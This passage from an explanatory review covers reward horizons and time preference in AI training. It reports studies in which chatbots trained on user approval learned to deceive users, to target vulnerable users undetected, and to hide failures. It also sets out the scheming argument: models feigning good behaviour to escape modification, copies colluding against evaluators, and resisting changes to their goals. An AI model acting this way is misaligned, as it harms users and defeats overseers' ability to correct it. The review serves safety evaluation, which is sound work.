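A company that measured only current satisfaction would choose the recommender without the penalty, even though that recommender did much worse by the other two standards. The result depends on how the researchers programmed the users to change, so it shows that such a conflict can arise but not how large it is on a real platform.

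### Language models trained on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for similar behavior in chat assistants. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from simulated users. The users discussed harmful habits, tried to make bookings but failed, asked whether to do something risky, or raised political topics.

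The model had been through safety training and mostly behaved well at first. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage harmful wishes, hide failed bookings, leave out risks and agree with extreme opinions. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became significantly more harmful.

In the conversations about harmful habits, the researchers then made only 2% of users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from background information and treated the others appropriately. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity matched those of the original model. Even if every conversation with the vulnerable 2% were harmful, someone who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Paid evaluators are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about the individual who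 will judge it.

The remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking task it led the assistant to stop lying that bookings had succeeded and instead discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect.

The conversations contained only one or two assistant turns, so the results show that manipulation can occur over a short horizon, but not that a longer one makes it worse. In exploratory experiments with up to ten steps, training was unstable and harmful behavior didn't increase significantly. Williams and colleagues attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. That is a reasonable inference from the theory, but their experiments don't confirm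 it.

The researchers also admit that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic, such as users having a good experience after following risky advice. Evidence from real people is less extreme. In its reports on the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI doesn't describe the model singling out vulnerable users. But a developer who rewarded the interest in AI companionship that Kirk and colleagues measured would be rewarding a preference the assistant had helped create.

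Later methods give models more information about each user. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models on real conversations, with rewards that account for a user's long-term history. The models became better at personalization and following instructions. The same kind of information could help a model identify users whose approval is easy to win, so developers who use this information have more reason to check how the model treats different groups of users.

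*Long-term Measurements* (2026) criticizes current training for considering only immediate preferences, which may deteriorate over time. It proposes collecting preferences over longer periods and including signs of harm, such as users losing their own skills, in the reward. This would reveal harms that single ratings miss. But if the agent's reward depends on users' later responses, the agent also has an incentive to influence those responses. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping some long-term measurements out of training and using them only to check whether the measurements used in the reward still reflect how users are doing.

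## Whether a trained model keeps the horizon it was trained on

A developer can limit how far ahead the training objective counts rewards by setting γ to 0 or ending every episode after one reply, but this doesn't determine what the trained model will aim at. Suppose a shop trains its assistant on single conversations and rewards it whenever a shopper leaves satisfied. Training might produce a model that tries to satisfy the current shopper, or one that tries to maximize the number of satisfied shoppers this year. If nothing the assistant does in one conversation affects another, both models give the same replies and earn the same reward. They may behave differently after release, for example if the assistant can leave notes for later conversations or learns that the shop plans to replace it.

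Here, an outcome counts as a model's goal if the model keeps choosing actions that lead to it, even in situations unlike those in training. A *beyond-episode goal* is a goal about outcomes after the episode ends.

### What an episode boundary selects for

Suppose the assistant can press shoppers to recommend the shop to friends. This annoys the current shopper and lowers the reward from 1 to 0.8, but brings in five satisfied shoppers next month. A model with the year-long goal would do it, and training would then make the behavior less likely. An episode boundary therefore selects against giving up reward now for a later benefit, but not against the long-term goal itself if pursuing it doesn't lower the reward within the episode.

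The boundary may also not be where the developer put it. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023), about whether advanced AIs might perform well in training in order to gain power later, distinguishes two kinds of episode. The *intuitive episode* is a natural unit such as one conversation. The *incentivized episode* is the period over which training pushes the model to improve results. If the assistant's behavior in one conversation affects its ratings in the next, and training responds to this, the incentivized episode is longer than a conversation.

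### Learners that were supposed to be myopic

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how this can happen by having an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The table gives the agent's reward.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. An agent with γ = 0 should therefore always defect, for an average reward of −0.5 per step, although always cooperating would average 0. With a standard learning algorithm, the agents almost always learned to defect, as intended.

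The researchers then added *population-based training*, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate. It trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The rewards stayed the same and every agent still learned with γ = 0, but many now cooperated. An agent's score when the copying happens depends partly on its own previous move, so the process can favor agents that have been cooperating. Cooperation was more common in large populations and when copying was frequent.

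Some agents cooperated even without a population. With Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the average reward of each action, 10 of 30 agents with γ = 0 kept cooperating most of the time. Because an agent usually repeats its last move, it mostly defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, so its estimate for cooperating is higher. This happened only when the researchers started the agents in the cooperative state with a planted memory of a bad result from defecting. Otherwise, they always learned to defect.

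In a simulated news recommender, showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. With population-based training, the recommender learned to predict clicks accurately sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so testing a training method only on weak systems can make it look safer than it is.

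Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating agents through copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to a different agent. This brought cooperation down to nearly the original level in most versions of the prisoner's dilemma, though agents in some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Rotation didn't help in the recommender simulation, where the copies ended up with different users, who needed different recommendations.

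A company can create a similar outer loop if it trains an assistant on single replies but chooses between finished versions by how many users return. OpenAI, for instance, measures usage in its A/B tests. Choosing between a few versions selects much less strongly than repeatedly copying the best of a thousand agents, but it can still reward effects that the training objective leaves out.

The agents in the prisoner's dilemma didn't need a long-term goal to cooperate. In the population experiments, each agent's policy was a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting, so it couldn't represent the future. Behavior that increases later reward is therefore not enough to show that a model has a goal about later outcomes.

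### How a goal could outlast the episode

The argument that a more capable model could acquire such a goal and hide it has four premises:

1. *Training produces a beyond-episode goal.* "Satisfied shoppers" and "satisfied shoppers before this chat closes" earn the same reward, so training may produce the version without the time limit.
2. *The model understands its situation.* It knows that developers will modify it if it scores badly and may release it if it scores well.
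3. *Scoring well serves the goal.* A model that developers modify may lose the goal, while one they release may get to pursue it.
4. *The model plans accordingly.* It behaves as the developers want for as long as this improves its later prospects.

Training would then reinforce the model's good behavior without removing the motive behind it. Carlsmith points out that if performing well in training is a good way to gain power, a very wide variety of goals would motivate a model to do so. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but the number of such goals doesn't determine how likely training is to produce one.

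A model could develop a long-term goal first, and that goal could start to motivate good performance once the model understands training. Or training could create the goal, because a model that aims to gain power later tries harder to score well now. The second route requires training to find a long-term goal that improves the score more than a simpler change, such as making the model pursue reward itself.

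The main objection to the first premise is that training doesn't directly reward anything after the incentivized episode, so a model that only wants to do the task can score just as well without a longer plan. A model with a long-term goal also loses reward whenever it acts on the goal too early. Developers can increase the pressure against such goals with *adversarial training*, in which they offer the model a later benefit in exchange for a small immediate loss and penalize it for accepting. But once the model recognizes these offers as tests, it can refuse them and keep the goal, so adversarial training is most useful before the second premise becomes true.

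Developers may also want models to have long-term goals. A company might ask a model for the highest possible profit in a year, and Carlsmith notes that even ordinary safety training aims at distant outcomes. If a user asks for help building a bomb, the training episode ends with the model's reply, but the developer wants the model to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for a decade.

Much useful work doesn't require a model with long-term goals, however. Carlsmith's examples include finding bugs, running short experiments and writing research papers under supervision. He also imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year but doesn't know how. An AI that optimizes only for a good rating on its next suggestion could still guide them to that goal, provided they can recognize good suggestions. MONA relies on the same principle. If the evaluator can't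 tell good suggestions from bad ones, the AI will probably produce a plan that looks good but fails, rather than a plan to take power.

Carlsmith acknowledges that some tasks may be too hard to check, that developers may be unable to control which goals a model acquires, and that someone could easily turn a powerful short-term system into a long-term one. He also sees competition as a problem, and thinks people may well train models with long-term goals even where short-term ones would do. Training software agents on whole tasks already lengthens the incentivized episode, but a coding task still ends long before the distant future that scheming would involve.

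### Trying to make the goals themselves myopic

Some researchers have proposed building agents that are myopic in their reasoning as well as their training. Such an agent might imitate a person one step at a time or be approval-directed, as in Christiano's proposal. It seems to have no reason to hide a goal during training, since hiding one means giving something up now for a later benefit. But an agent that values only present outcomes can still behave as if it valued future ones.

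Suppose an exaggerated promise raises the assistant's reward by 1 in the current conversation and lowers it by 10 in the next. An assistant that values only the current conversation has an apparent reason to make the promise, but it may refrain if it reasons that the same model handled the previous conversation and probably made the same choice. It then expects 1 − 10 = −9 in the current conversation if it makes the promise and 0 if it doesn't. This is good for shoppers, but the same reasoning could lead copies of a model to cooperate in hiding something from their evaluators.

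Ordinary reinforcement learning should discourage this reasoning, because making the promise earns 1 more reward whatever happened in the previous conversation. But selection between whole policies can favor it, as it did in the population experiments.

An agent may also be unsure which episode it is in. Suppose the promise instead causes a loss of 10 in every conversation after the thousandth, including the current one if it comes that late. If the agent assigns probability p to being past the thousandth, the promise is worth 1 − 10p to it, so it won't make the promise when p is above 10%. Similarly, a model that can't tell training from real use may behave well in training because it might already be in the situation it wants to reach.

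The agent may also act out of reciprocity toward an earlier version of itself. If it believes that the earlier version allowed it to exist only because it would later serve that version's aims, it may serve them even if doing so reduces its current reward.

A designer could try to build an agent that ignores its connections to other versions of itself. Such an agent would do worse in some situations, so a capable one might have reason to change how it makes decisions. Getting an agent to ignore these connections might also be as hard as giving it the right goals. Even a myopic model, which doesn't plan for the future, could have an unsafe goal, such as concealing a particular fault at every step.

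### Asking models to choose between now and later

Researchers usually measure a language model's patience by offering it hypothetical money. *EconEvals* (2025) had 16 models choose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger amount after one month to five years. The answers implied interest rates of 3.8% to 11.4% a year, so the models required between about $104 and $112 in a year to give up $100 now. For most models, a single interest rate described the choices well, and the fit tended to be better for newer models. Giving the user one of 36 names made no significant difference in the six models tested.

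*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and another amount up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic discount curve, and this type of curve fit the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. But the main analysis left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve, so it can't show how common consistent preferences are.

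A more detailed study, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026), found that a model's apparent patience can depend on how it is measured. The researchers gave small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family a standard set of 27 money choices and used the answers to estimate k, the steepness of the hyperbolic curve, with delays measured in days. Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025, compared with 0.013 for people in an earlier study. At those rates, a reward loses half its value when delayed by 400 days for the model and by 77 days for people.

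The researchers then adjusted the later amount in each question to find where the model switched from taking the money now to waiting. Measured this way, Qwen3-4B's median k was 0.018, about seven times higher than before. When they also told it to reason in writing, it often refused to wait for even 20 times as much money. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week because the money would be available immediately. In another test, the model played a heroin user choosing between $47 now and a larger amount later. It gave nearly identical reasons for taking the $47 when the later amount was $924 and when it was $925, but chose to wait in the second case.

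Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave 30 models 960 investment questions each. Each question offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger amount, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Most questions also set a date by which the money would be needed. When that date was one, two or five years away, only the smaller amount would arrive in time, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the version they studied most closely, chose the larger amount about half the time. When the money was needed in two years, reversing the order of the options changed its answer in every pair of questions. Several leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

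Without a deadline, neither option is wrong, so the answers show what a model prefers by default. The table shows how often five models chose the ten-year investment.

| Model | Ten-year option listed second | Ten-year option listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |

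Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly picked whichever option came second, although it looks moderately patient when its choices are averaged over both orders, with the ten-year option chosen 62% of the time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 consistently preferred waiting by default, even though it couldn't apply a deadline.

*EconEvals* also reversed the order of the options in half of its questions. A model that always picked the second option would have chosen to wait half the time at every amount, and no interest rate would fit those answers well. The good fit therefore suggests that order mattered less in *EconEvals*, perhaps because its questions were simpler.

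### Instructions, roles and repeated temptation

An assistant should adapt to users who want different things, but instructions would have little effect on its patience if that were a fixed trait. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Only two, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini, changed their choices substantially in the instructed direction. Some of the others gave the same answer every time, while GPT-4o's answers were scattered. The amounts were around 20 cents, so the choices may be weak evidence about larger decisions.

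*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models rewards of about $25 to $85. People are normally more willing to wait when the premium is larger and less willing when the delay is longer, but most of the models tested didn't show this pattern.

A version of the Stanford marshmallow experiment comes closer to testing behavior, because the model has to keep waiting. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) told Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at each step that another minute had passed. The model could eat a marshmallow for a reward of 1 or wait until the end for 2. It waited to the end in 75.9% of 19,200 runs, and about half of the failures came at the very start.

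In any given minute, the odds of eating were 66 times higher when the model played a child than an adult. When Manakina and colleagues removed both the age and the instruction about how much it liked sweets, the model almost always waited. Requiring the model to question itself before each decision raised the odds of eating by 42%, although the researchers had expected this to help it wait. The experiment measures how one model plays a described character. The rewards were part of the simulation and didn't train the model.

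### Finding and changing time preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that determine its choices. They copied internal activity from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another and checked whether the answer changed. This and other methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, especially layer 24, where the model combines information from different parts of the prompt. The model's internal activity represented time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. The model turned this information into a preference for one option between the end of the user's message and the start of its reply.

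Adding a pattern of activity associated with long-term answers shifted that preference. At the best setting, it raised the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. But the same layers also carried information about the reliability of a chain of reasoning, which is unrelated, so they aren't dedicated to patience.

Mráz and Shenk (2026) got larger effects in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They found an activation pattern that distinguished long-term from short-term answers to general questions, then added or subtracted it while the model made choices about money. Without this intervention, the model required an average of 2.67 times as much money to wait. Strongly subtracting the pattern raised the average to 8.34, and adding it lowered the average to 1.12. Random patterns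 of the same strength had much smaller effects.

Mráz and Shenk warn that the pattern may include more than time, because long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and preventive. Even a pattern that contained only time wouldn't show that the model has a long-term goal, because a model needs to represent "in ten years" to answer a question about a pension, whether or not it has any goal beyond the reply.

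### What would count as evidence

The money questions mostly measure what a model would recommend or what it says it would choose. An assistant with low discounting could recommend saving for retirement without having any interest in events after the conversation. The choices in Rios-Sialer and colleagues' questionnaires were hypothetical, and Qwen3-4B's answers to one set of questions didn't predict its answers to a slightly different set. Such answers are a poor basis for predicting what a model would do with real opportunities.

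*Utility Engineering* is more relevant because it had models compare futures in which their own preferences had changed. Larger models were less favorable to futures that reversed their strongest preferences. A model that acted on this attitude would have a reason to protect its goals from further training, as the third premise requires. But these were also stated preferences, and the paper says they don't show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

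A better test would let the model give up reward in an episode to affect something after it, and vary whether the action has that effect. Suppose an assistant accepts a lower rating to save a note for later conversations, but stops doing so when it learns that the shop deletes all notes. If it does this across many differently worded situations, without being told to prepare for later, a goal that extends beyond the episode is a good explanation. Krueger and colleagues' one-number agents would fail this test because they couldn't respond to information about whether cooperating still had a later benefit.

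The content of the goal matters too. A model that refuses to help build a bomb, and accepts a bad rating for it, also gives up reward because of what might happen years later, and developers want it to. Evidence of scheming would have to show the model protecting its own influence or goals, especially by behaving differently when it believes nobody is watching.

Repeatedly passing up such opportunities is evidence against a beyond-episode goal, as is making choices that reverse when the options are reordered. But a scheming model that recognizes the test would also pass up the opportunities. Negative results are therefore most informative for models too weak to recognize tests, including early versions saved during a capable model's training. For later versions, researchers would also need internal evidence that predicts the model's choices in situations it doesn't recognize as tests.
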